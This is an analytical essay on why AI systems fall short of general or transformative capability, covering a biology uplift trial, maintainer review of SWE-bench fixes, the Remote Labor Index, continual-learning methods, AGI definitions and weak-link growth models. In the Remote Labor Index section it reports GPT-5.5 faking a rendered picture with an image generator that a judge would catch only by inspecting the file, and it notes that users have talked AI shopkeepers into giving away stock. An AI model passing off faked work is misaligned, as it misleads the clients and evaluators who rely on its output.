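If words could convey manual skill, a chatbot with textbook knowledge should help a beginner a great deal. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025 to work on five laboratory tasks without a teacher. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

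The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), as did five without AI (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial couldn't detect a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but its interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, also includes no effect.

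Both groups could read instructions and watch videos, so the trial measured only what AI advice added to those. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that a demonstration conveys more of a manual skill than text does. Lack of manual skill did not explain every failure, since the models often recommended the wrong materials on one task.

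Growing cells calls for careful handling and a trained eye, which beginners usually learn from a mentor, and the researchers expected it to be difficult. But 55% of the group without AI succeeded, as did 69% of the group with it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People can evidently learn some hands-on skills from written or filmed advice if they also get weeks of practice.

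The trial used AI models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, so it doesn't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 could help. Participants also made limited use of the models they had. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image, so the models had to advise them without seeing their work.

### What the missing recordings would cost

Goldberg's 100,000 years come to 876 million hours. Collecting that much data in one year would take 438,000 people, each recording 2,000 hours of work with handheld grippers or exoskeletons. At $20 an hour, their wages would be about $17.5 billion. Equipment would cost extra, and finding enough variety would be harder than finding enough people. Companies may need far less data, since Xiaomi's model improved substantially with 2,500 hours, but raising a 75% success rate to one that an employer would accept could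 take much more.

The training signal for movement exists, and the only obstacle to collecting it is the expense. Touch also provides useful information, since people rely on it all day, but more funding alone won't be enough to record it. Someone first has to work out which parts of it a robot needs. The exoskeleton in the GR00T 2 demonstration recorded force at the fingertips, while a human hand also senses vibration, temperature and the stretching of the skin. A fair test of Brooks's claim would be to train the same model on the same demonstrations with and without the force readings, then compare how well the two versions take a match from a box and light it.

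## Knowledge held inside one workplace

Some knowledge exists in only one organisation, such as who really approves a purchase, which rules everybody ignores and what the boss counts as finished. New employees pick it up over months. Often nobody has written it down, and no shared model is trained on it. By contrast, a robotics company can pay strangers to record how they fold shirts, because people fold shirts much the same way in every house.

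### Code that passes its tests and still gets rejected

Researchers can measure a small part of this gap in open-source software, because every project has maintainers who decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest from September 2025. The changes were attempts to fix 95 of the 500 faults in SWE-bench Verified, a screened version of the SWE-bench test. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which changes came from a person.

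On average, the models' fixes passed the automatic tests for about 56% of the faults, but the maintainers would have accepted fixes for only about 21%. That means they would have accepted roughly 37% of the fixes that passed. This figure understates the models' performance, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes. Dividing 37 by 68 gives about 55%, so even after this adjustment the maintainers would have rejected almost half of the passing AI fixes.

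Maintainers rejected some fixes mainly because they didn't solve the problem or contained bugs, some because they broke other parts of the program, and others for poor code, such as code that was wordy or ignored the project's standards. Only a project's own standards are local knowledge, so the rejection rate overstates how much local knowledge the models lacked. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly rose, but quality became a larger part of the problem. Many fixes that would have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality.

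Maintainers' decisions on the human fixes show how hard such standards are to specify. On average, maintainers rated these fixes as 90% of the way to acceptable, but they rejected about a third of them. A newcomer to a project has to learn the preferences of particular reviewers, which may have changed since the last accepted fix.

METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't meet the standard. Each model had one attempt, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. If so, the models mostly lacked information that a maintainer could have given them in a few sentences, if the maintainer had realized they needed it.

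Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that accepted changes often grew out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, and that a test written for one change may reject another valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample, accounting for one of the 27 faults METR checked.

Newer models may do better than METR's five, but the standard is still hard to meet. In June 2026 Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, published a benchmark that scores whether maintainers would accept a model's code changes. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that the top score on its hardest tasks was 13.4%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Those tasks were chosen for difficulty, so the score is weak evidence of how models do on everyday changes.

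### Freelance projects with a written brief

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to other kinds of computer work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes its 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, data analysis and video animation. Professionals spent over 6,000 hours on them and earned more than $140,000. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects where they rate its work at least as good.

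The latest scores come from Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news report on the 10 November ranking. The July score comes from *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, one of the benchmark's two developers.

| Date | Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
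| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The best score has doubled about every three months and can double only once more. Some of the early rise came from giving the agents better tools. By July, they had a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, because the agents doing the work rarely criticised it themselves.

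The developers tried to replace the human judges with an AI agent, which would also have given them a cheap training signal. They tuned the agent to agree with people on older models, but it then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from the human judges. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order. A judge can go wrong on projects like one in which the client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a crude 3D model and faked the picture with an image generator, which a judge would notice only by inspecting the 3D file. A model trained against a judge that didn't inspect the file could learn to fake more pictures.

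These results provide little evidence about workplace knowledge, because each project comes with a brief and the necessary files. Welingelichte Kringen notes that the test includes no conversations with the client and no months-long assignments. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) similarly argue that a high score wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs. The results do show how much a model can achieve once somebody has worked out what they want and written it down.

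Hong came closer to testing a job by using Epoch AI's own tasks. The six models that fell short included the two that scored highest on Epoch's index of general ability. The models may have lacked knowledge of how Epoch works, or Epoch's tasks may have been harder than the freelance ones.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI companies don't expect models to learn on the job soon. The companies pay for training that teaches AI to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, while people don't need a special training phase for every program they might one day use. Patel reasons that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn as people do. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines here as AI able to automate about 95% of knowledge jobs, isn't close either if models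 won't soon learn this way.

Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work had included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel thinks this misses why people are useful. Labs prepare slides differently, and next week the biologist will have some other small task, so it wouldn't be worth building a training pipeline for each case.

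The spending Patel describes has created a market for practice environments, such as copies of websites and office software. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* compares the sellers to shovel sellers in a gold rush. Scale AI, once a leading supplier of training data, lost much of its business with AI companies because they didn't want Meta, which had become closely linked to Scale, to see the data they valued most. Surge and other suppliers have picked up that business. Labelbox, which sponsors Patel's podcast, advertises tools for adjusting the difficulty of tasks and a network of experts who write them. Difficulty matters because a model trained with standard RLVR learns nothing from a task that it passes on every attempt or fails on every attempt.

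Companies also buy demonstrations. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who writes that billions of dollars have been spent on having doctors and people with PhDs write questions, answers and the reasoning behind them. Millidge compares this to the expert systems of earlier decades, when programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their knowledge as rules. He takes the need for so much expert help as a sign that models still lack something basic about learning, and it made him expect AGI slightly later.

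A supplier can sell the same practice spreadsheet to every AI company. A replica of one accounting firm's approval process would be of little use outside that firm, so suppliers probably won't build one, however large the market grows.

### Other reasons to buy the training

A company could expect models to learn on the job within two years and still pay to train them on Excel now, because it wants a product to sell in the meantime. Teaching a common tool once is also cheaper than having millions of copies of a model learn it separately. Patel accepts this argument for browsers and similar tools, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company.

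Dario Amodei gave a different reply in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that Anthropic wants enough variety in its training environments for a general ability to emerge, as happened with text prediction, and isn't trying to cover every skill. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and such models generalised poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet. Amodei recalls that when he gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, a crude form of linear regression that nobody had taught it.

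If he is right, buying thousands of environments is a way to produce a fast learner. Both theories predict this spending, so it can't show which one is right. A better test would be to train models on different numbers of environments, put them in an unfamiliar workplace, and see whether those trained on more environments need fewer corrections before they do the job well. Zeng and colleagues varied the number of environments, but they measured how well models solved new puzzles, not how quickly the models learned from a new employer.

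Amodei also doubts that learning on the job requires any change to a model's weights. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his taste and his audience's. When he asks a language model to pick the best clips from a transcript, it does perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and he has no lasting way to help it improve. Amodei answered that a good enough model could study the old interviews, the history of edits and the audience's reactions, and could question Patel and his staff. He guessed, with about even odds, that this was one to three years away.

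Amodei's main evidence is coding. He said that unfamiliarity with a company's code is not among the main complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the model can read the code in minutes. Patel objected that programmers are unusual in leaving so much of what a newcomer needs in one place. METR's rejections give Patel's objection some support, since the models could read the code and still broke some projects' standards. Those models are now old, however, and Amodei is describing a product his company sells.

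### Fitting the job into the context window

The simplest way to give a model workplace knowledge is to let it read everything. Amodei compares a million tokens to days or weeks of human reading, and says that lengthening the context is an engineering problem. Developers have to train models on long contexts and then have enough memory to run them.

That memory grows with every token a model reads, because the model stores intermediate results for each one so that it doesn't have to compute them again. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts this at 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open model. A million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, while the model's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take 140 gigabytes. Someone who read for 40 hours a week at 250 words a minute would get through about 21 million tokens in six months. Storing the results for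 all those tokens would take nearly 7 terabytes for a single user, or 48 times the size of the model. Newer designs store less per token, and a model wouldn't need to keep everything it read.

Training compresses far more. Llama 3's weights hold 16 bits each and the model learned from 15 trillion tokens, so

70 billion × 16 / 15 trillion ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

The context stores about 35 million times as much. Patel thinks this compression is part of what makes learning useful, because a person who has learned a job remembers how things work there and forgets most of the individual emails.

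A context window also can't include knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, everyone in an office may know that the deputy's approval is the one that counts, without anyone having recorded it. The model would have to ask, or infer it from who answers which messages.

### Leaving notes

A model can write down what it has learned and read the notes at the start of the next session. Notes are easy to make, the user can correct them, and they suit facts such as the deputy's role. They work only if the model records the right things and later checks them. Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' shop, wrote an attendance policy but months later searched for it only when prompted.

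Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next beginner. However good the notes become, each new player is still a beginner. The objection is weaker for office work, where a model already has most of the general skills and needs to know how a particular office differs from others.

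### Changing the weights from use

Cursor, a code editor, has a model that does learn from its users. The model suggests the programmer's next edit. According to Patel, it handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept.

This works because all the users teach the model the same thing. A programmer who sees 1,000 suggestions a day would need about 1,100 years to supply as many examples as Cursor collects in a day. Pooling the data provides enough examples to teach habits that programmers share, but it doesn't work for local ones. If half of the firms want a comment above every function and the other half forbid it, the pooled data gives the model conflicting examples. Developers could train a separate copy for each firm, but each copy would have only that firm's examples, and current training methods need many more examples than a person does.

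Patel calls word-for-word prediction of transcripts the wrong target for getting more out of a few sessions, since nobody becomes good at a job by memorising every conversation. Training a model this way also risks overwriting what it already knew. An employee keeps a handful of lessons from a week's work, and the difficulty is finding an update to the model that does the same.

### On-policy self-distillation

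One candidate is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has been through a long session teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. Patel outlines the idea, which works roughly like this:

1. The model works for a user over a long session, and its context fills up with documents, corrections and results. The model with this context is the teacher.
2. A copy with the same weights but without the context attempts a task from the same job. This copy is the student.
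3. At each token of the student's answer, a program compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the possible next tokens.
4. The program adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
5. After enough attempts, the student should behave as if it remembered the session, and the developer can discard the context.

"On-policy" means that the student practises on answers it wrote itself, so it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

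Suppose the task is to send an invoice for approval. For the recipient, the student might give "director" a probability of 70% and "deputy" 2%, while the teacher, which has a record of the director ignoring three invoices, gives "deputy" 90%. The update then changes the student's probabilities a lot at that word and very little at "Dear" or "attached", where they are already close to the teacher's. RLVR would give the whole email one score, and somebody would need to supply a check. The teacher's probabilities provide a signal at every token without such a check.

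Self-distillation depends on the teacher having learned the right lesson. It would have made Mona's decision to stop buying fresh food harder to reverse, for example, because a developer can delete a bad note more easily than undo a change to the weights. The update would also need some protection against false or malicious statements by users, who have already talked AI shopkeepers into giving away stock.

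Another technical weakness is that if the student makes an error early in an answer, the rest of the answer builds on it, and the teacher is left commenting on a situation it would never have got into. Patel thinks a variant called trajectory-refined distillation can fix this by having the teacher rewrite the answer from the error onwards. He presents the whole approach as promising but gives no results from a real workplace, so it is unclear how many sessions a model would need or how much it would forget.

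### Practising in a workplace the model imagines

Patel's more speculative proposal is "dreaming", in which a model builds a simulation of its job and practises there between sessions. He points to EfficientZero, a game-playing system that would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after both had played for two hours. For every step in the real game, it plays dozens of simulated games, so it gets much more practice than two hours of real play would give it. A language model might similarly write practice tasks for one user's job and train on them overnight, though this would take a great deal of computing.

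A model can learn the rules of an Atari game by playing for long enough, but it learns the rules of a workplace slowly. If it doesn't yet know that the deputy approves invoices, it will simulate an office in which the director does, and a thousand simulated years of practice could train it to ask the wrong person. Dreaming, or practising in a simulation the model builds itself, therefore looks more useful for rehearsing skills whose rules the model has already seen, such as working with the firm's software, than for discovering how the firm's people behave.

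### What deployed systems had learned by 2026

In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He expected gradual progress, as with in-context learning after GPT-3. Two months later, Amodei said there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, though he expected trillions of dollars in revenue even without a solution.

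The deployed systems with the best public record have learned either one skill from all their users, as Cursor's model does, or many things from one employer through context and notes. Patel knew of no released model whose weights learned different things for different users. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's computing goes to serving customers, and complains that almost none of that use improves the model. Firms would also have to agree to share the data. He guesses that by the end of 2027 an agent will work alongside someone for a week and get a thumbs up or down, after which the base model will absorb what the agent learned. A single rating for a week's work provides little information for training, and a boss who approves the work may have missed mistakes in it.

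Andon Labs' café is one of the longer public trials of an AI system in a single workplace. The system, Mona, had seven months of orders, sales and staff messages to learn from, but its reported improvements followed its switch from Gemini to GPT-5.5.

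## What general and transformative systems need to be able to do

After seven months of records, Mona still hadn't inferred that a café needs food at lunchtime. Whether a system with gaps like this could count as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition, and researchers disagree about whether to measure the work a system can do, its mental abilities or how efficiently it learns. Its effect on the economy is a separate question, because AI might have large effects while still lacking important skills.

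### What counts as general

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because of the word "most", a system could be bad at handling objects and running companies and still qualify if it outperformed people at enough other work. The charter doesn't explain how to count the work, for example by hours or by wages. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI.

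Forecasters need a more exact definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

This definition leaves out manual work but includes the work of managers and scientists, so poor business or research judgement could disqualify a system. But it allows a system to fail at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and a simple count weights all tasks equally, even though one bad decision like Mona's can outweigh many routine tasks done well. Nobody has a full list of the tasks, either. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argues that the field has never described what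 people do at work, such as how a support specialist decides when to ask a colleague for help.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures mental abilities instead of jobs. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it tests come from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and each counts for 10% of the score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, and zero for storing long-term memories. These scores show how the definition works, but they are too old to show where the best models now stand.

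The list leaves out movement, touch and specialist know-how, so a system could score 100% without being able to run a shop or choose a research project. But it couldn't score 100% without long-term memory, which the researchers test with requests such as formatting a balance sheet to a standard that colleagues agreed earlier in the week. They don't accept a long context window as a substitute because they think it fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. Amodei hopes a model can learn a job by reading everything about it, which would work only if the researchers are wrong about context windows.

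*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it. OpenAI's definition requires a high degree of autonomy, so a very capable system that waits for instructions might meet the first definition but not OpenAI's.

### Adding up an uneven profile

Adding up the ten scores can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, and recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, similarly objects to weighting the scores equally, and doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions is generally intelligent.

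*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares ways of combining the scores, some of which penalize weak abilities more than a simple average does. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total from 57% to zero. If GPT-5 had earned just 1 point out of 10 for memory storage, its geometric mean would have been 49%. Such a small improvement surely doesn't take a system from no general intelligence to half of it, so a single total is a poor guide under either formula.

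### Learning efficiency as the test

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. He argues against measuring a list of skills, because developers can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A fair comparison therefore has to control for what each system already knew, how much it practised, and how different the new task was from the old ones.

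On this definition, an AI company that buys a thousand practice environments may get a more skilled model but not a more general one. The model becomes more general only if the variety of environments also helps it learn unfamiliar tasks, as Amodei expects.

Chollet also treats generality as a matter of degree within some range of tasks, since people have gaps in their abilities too. For example, people are good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. We still call people generally intelligent because they learn so many of the tasks that matter to them. By the same reasoning, an AI system that lacks a skill can still count as general if it could learn that skill about as efficiently as a person.

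The table applies each definition to three of the gaps.

| Definition | Could a general system lack manual skill? | Could it lack business or research judgement? | Could it be unable to learn how a workplace runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Yes, if it beat people at most other valuable work | Yes, on the same condition | Probably not, since so many jobs depend on it |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Yes | Only if the lack affected no more than a tenth of each occupation's tasks | Probably not |
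| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No, if the cause is a lack of long-term memory |
| Chollet | Yes, if it could learn efficiently | Yes, if it could learn efficiently | No, if the cause is inefficient learning |

The inability to learn how a workplace operates is the hardest gap to reconcile with any of the definitions. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* summarises an early 2025 discussion in which a group of AI specialists and economists broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last barriers to be overcome.

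### Judging a system by its effects

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. This definition doesn't list the skills such AI would need. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay from around 2023, argues for judging AI by its measured effect on the economy, because any list of skills might omit tasks that nobody has thought of.

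Experts seem to expect AI to have large effects before they expect a general system. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from spring 2026, they gave on average a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank with electricity in importance, a 24% chance that it will rank with agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will rank with the rise of humans. These add up to a 70% chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's.

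The panel's forecasts for AGI were much later. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast gives a 25% chance that this happens by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The overall chance by 2039 is therefore only about 20% (80% × 25%). The comparison is rough because it compares averages with medians, and because these are opinions about a technology that has often moved faster than the panel expected. But it does show that experts in the field treat the two milestones as distinct.

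### A model of the missing tasks

Economists have reason to think that a few missing skills could hold back the whole economy. Many tasks complement one another, so more of one is worth little without more of the others. For example, a restaurant that cooks twice as fast serves few extra meals if the waiters can't carry them.

Suppose that AI can do 80% of the tasks in an economy and people have to do the other 20%. If A is the output of each automated task and H is the output of each human task, total output is

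Y = 1 / (0.8/A + 0.2/H).

At the start, A, H and Y all equal 1. The formula works like a ten-hour job in which a machine can speed up eight of the hours. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, those eight hours shrink to about five minutes, but the other two hours remain. The job then goes almost five times as fast, and no further improvement to the machine can make it more than five times as fast.

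People freed from the automated tasks could help with the rest. The same workforce would then cover a fifth as many tasks, with five times as many people on each. If output rises in proportion, H becomes 5.

| Output per automated task (A) | Total output if nobody moves (H = 1) | Total output if freed workers move (H = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 20.8 |
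| Unlimited | 5 | 25 |

The ceiling depends on how many tasks remain and how badly the economy needs each of them. Economists measure the second factor with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which describes how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, an economy needs its tasks in fixed proportions, like the ingredients in a recipe. The formula above assumes σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3, which makes shortages harder to work around. Their model implies that if workers move freely and the output of automated tasks is unlimited, the ceiling is

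(1 / (1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)),

where β is the share of tasks that machines do. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of starting output.

| Share of tasks automated | Nobody moves, σ = 0.5 | Freed workers move, σ = 0.5 | Freed workers move, σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 95% | 20 | 400 | 72 |
| 100% | No ceiling | No ceiling | No ceiling |

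If σ = 0.5 and workers can move freely between tasks, then once AI has automated 80% of tasks and made them 100 times as productive, adding new skills is worth far more than perfecting old ones. Making the automated tasks infinitely productive would raise output by only a fifth, while automating 95% of tasks instead of 80% would raise the ceiling on output sixteenfold.

Even the lower ceilings in the table would allow a transformation. At 2% growth a year, an economy takes about 160 years to grow 25-fold and about 80 years to grow fivefold. A system that could only ever do four-fifths of all tasks might therefore still change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. But this depends on whether AI can do those four-fifths and whether the workers it frees can do the rest, since a redundant bookkeeper, for example, can't start work as a surgeon.

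### O-rings and weak links

In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, the qualities of the tasks in a production process multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the product. Kremer named the theory after the rubber seal that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies the idea to the tasks within a job, and gives the example of a drummer, for whom being on the beat most of the time is not good enough.

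Suppose a job has ten tasks and a worker does each one correctly 90% of the time. The whole job then succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If AI does nine of the tasks perfectly, the success rate rises to 90%, and the worker's remaining task causes every failure. Improving the worker's success rate on that task from 90% to 99% would raise the job's success rate by 3.5 percentage points before the automation and by 9 points after it.

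Gans and Goldfarb (2026) build on this effect in *O-Ring Automation*. A worker with fewer tasks can spend more time on each, and doing those tasks well becomes more valuable, so partial automation can raise workers' incomes. They conclude that forecasts that simply add up the tasks AI can do will overstate how many people it displaces.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones extended the argument to research in 2019. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, they say that growth may depend less on what we do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. If discovering a drug takes both reading papers and moving fluids between test tubes, the lab work still limits the pace of discovery even when a machine can read the papers instantly. Their model still allows explosive growth if AI automates every task in producing both goods and ideas.

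Computing provides some evidence that such weak links matter. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that people now have about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but aren't 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti add that the share of American business income going to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. Their theory predicts this when something becomes abundant and its complements don't.

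They also estimate how much growth came from automating new tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving, the model implies that they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. But the estimate depends on data about which tasks businesses had automated, which the economists collected by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. They call this measurement "heroic", and their paper is still preliminary.

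Their simulations of the future give very different results depending on the pace of automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, the last weak links disappear and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. That infinity comes from the mathematics and is not a literal forecast.

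### Working around the gap

Many AI researchers expect much faster change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take weak links. The formula is hard to dispute if a set of tasks stays with people. The better objections are about whether that set stays fixed and how much a firm needs those tasks.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a personal blog post giving one writer's forecast, argues that AI will take over the remaining tasks sooner than Jones expects. It reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but predicts at least 30% itself. The dispute is over how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks. We can't predict this from the history of computers, because they never learned to do most of the tasks that held them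 back.

A missing training signal would slow that process. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy that generates data, which expands the range of tasks that machines can do. When automation eventually becomes complete in this model, it always slows down towards the end. The human share of tasks shrinks as a power law. For example, it could be 20% after ten years, 10% after twenty and 5% after forty. With σ = 0.5 and workers free to move, the ceiling on output would still rise from 25 to 400 between years ten and forty. Growth can therefore be very fast even when automation finishes slowly, and the model produces explosive growth when the economy can also keep adding capital.

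Firms can also rearrange work around what AI can't do. Suppose a report takes six steps and AI can do three of them. If those steps alternate with human ones, someone has to hand work to the AI and check the result three times, but only once if the firm can put the three steps in a row. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, find that the steps AI performs tend to occur in such chains, and that jobs in which suitable steps are scattered use AI less. A small improvement that joins two chains can therefore produce a large gain. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, argues that standardised ways of passing work along can also cause sudden reorganisations.

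Andon Labs' businesses show that a firm can rearrange its work to drop a task that AI can't do, but only if its customers don't mind. A vending machine is a shop with most of the difficult tasks removed, and AI models eventually ran one well enough. Mona simplified the café in the same way by giving up fresh food, but the café lost customers as a result.

The other workaround, represented by H in the formula, is to have people supply the missing skill. Employees in the AI-run shop stocked shelves and dealt with customers, so the shop didn't need an AI that could do physical work. Relying on people limits the system when skilled people are scarce or the AI produces work faster than they can check it.

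### From code to released software

Software is a good test of these ideas because AI is unusually strong at writing code and each project records what happens after the code is written. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared how much each produced afterwards. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

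| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting the tools, as a multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to human work later in the process, such as reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, close to Jones and Tonetti's 0.3.

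Users gained even less. The researchers also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release hadn't risen in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

The figures may exaggerate the bottleneck. A team that releases software monthly makes twelve releases a year, however much it puts into each one, and the study couldn't measure quality directly. It also left out software that companies build for their own use. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, although tests with non-AI tools suggested this didn't explain the results.

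The study is good evidence that faster coding doesn't speed up delivery in proportion, but weaker evidence that the cause is a skill AI lacks. Maintainers rejected some code that passed its tests because it didn't meet their standards, which suggests that some review needs a skill the models lack. But a firm might also keep human reviewers out of caution, even when an AI could do the job. The bottleneck has eased as the tools have improved, since autocomplete alone raised releases by only 10%.

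### Large effects from few skills

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and make its dangers arrive sooner, because a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link is slow to improve but easy to break. For example, an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system.

Suppose a company has 100 computer systems, and an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each. The defender has to protect all 100, because the attacker needs to break into only one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting into at least one.

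Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI. One could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on infrastructure, and another could create a pandemic pathogen. A third could do all of AI research, and that one skill might be enough to develop many of the others.

The first of these now looks the least hypothetical. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach its "critical" level of cyber capability. Yet Astra fell short of a professional standard on most projects in the Remote Labor Index, and earned far less than it could have in the simulated vending business. OpenAI's rating describes what the model could do, not any damage it has done, but it is strong evidence that a dangerous skill can appear before a general system does.

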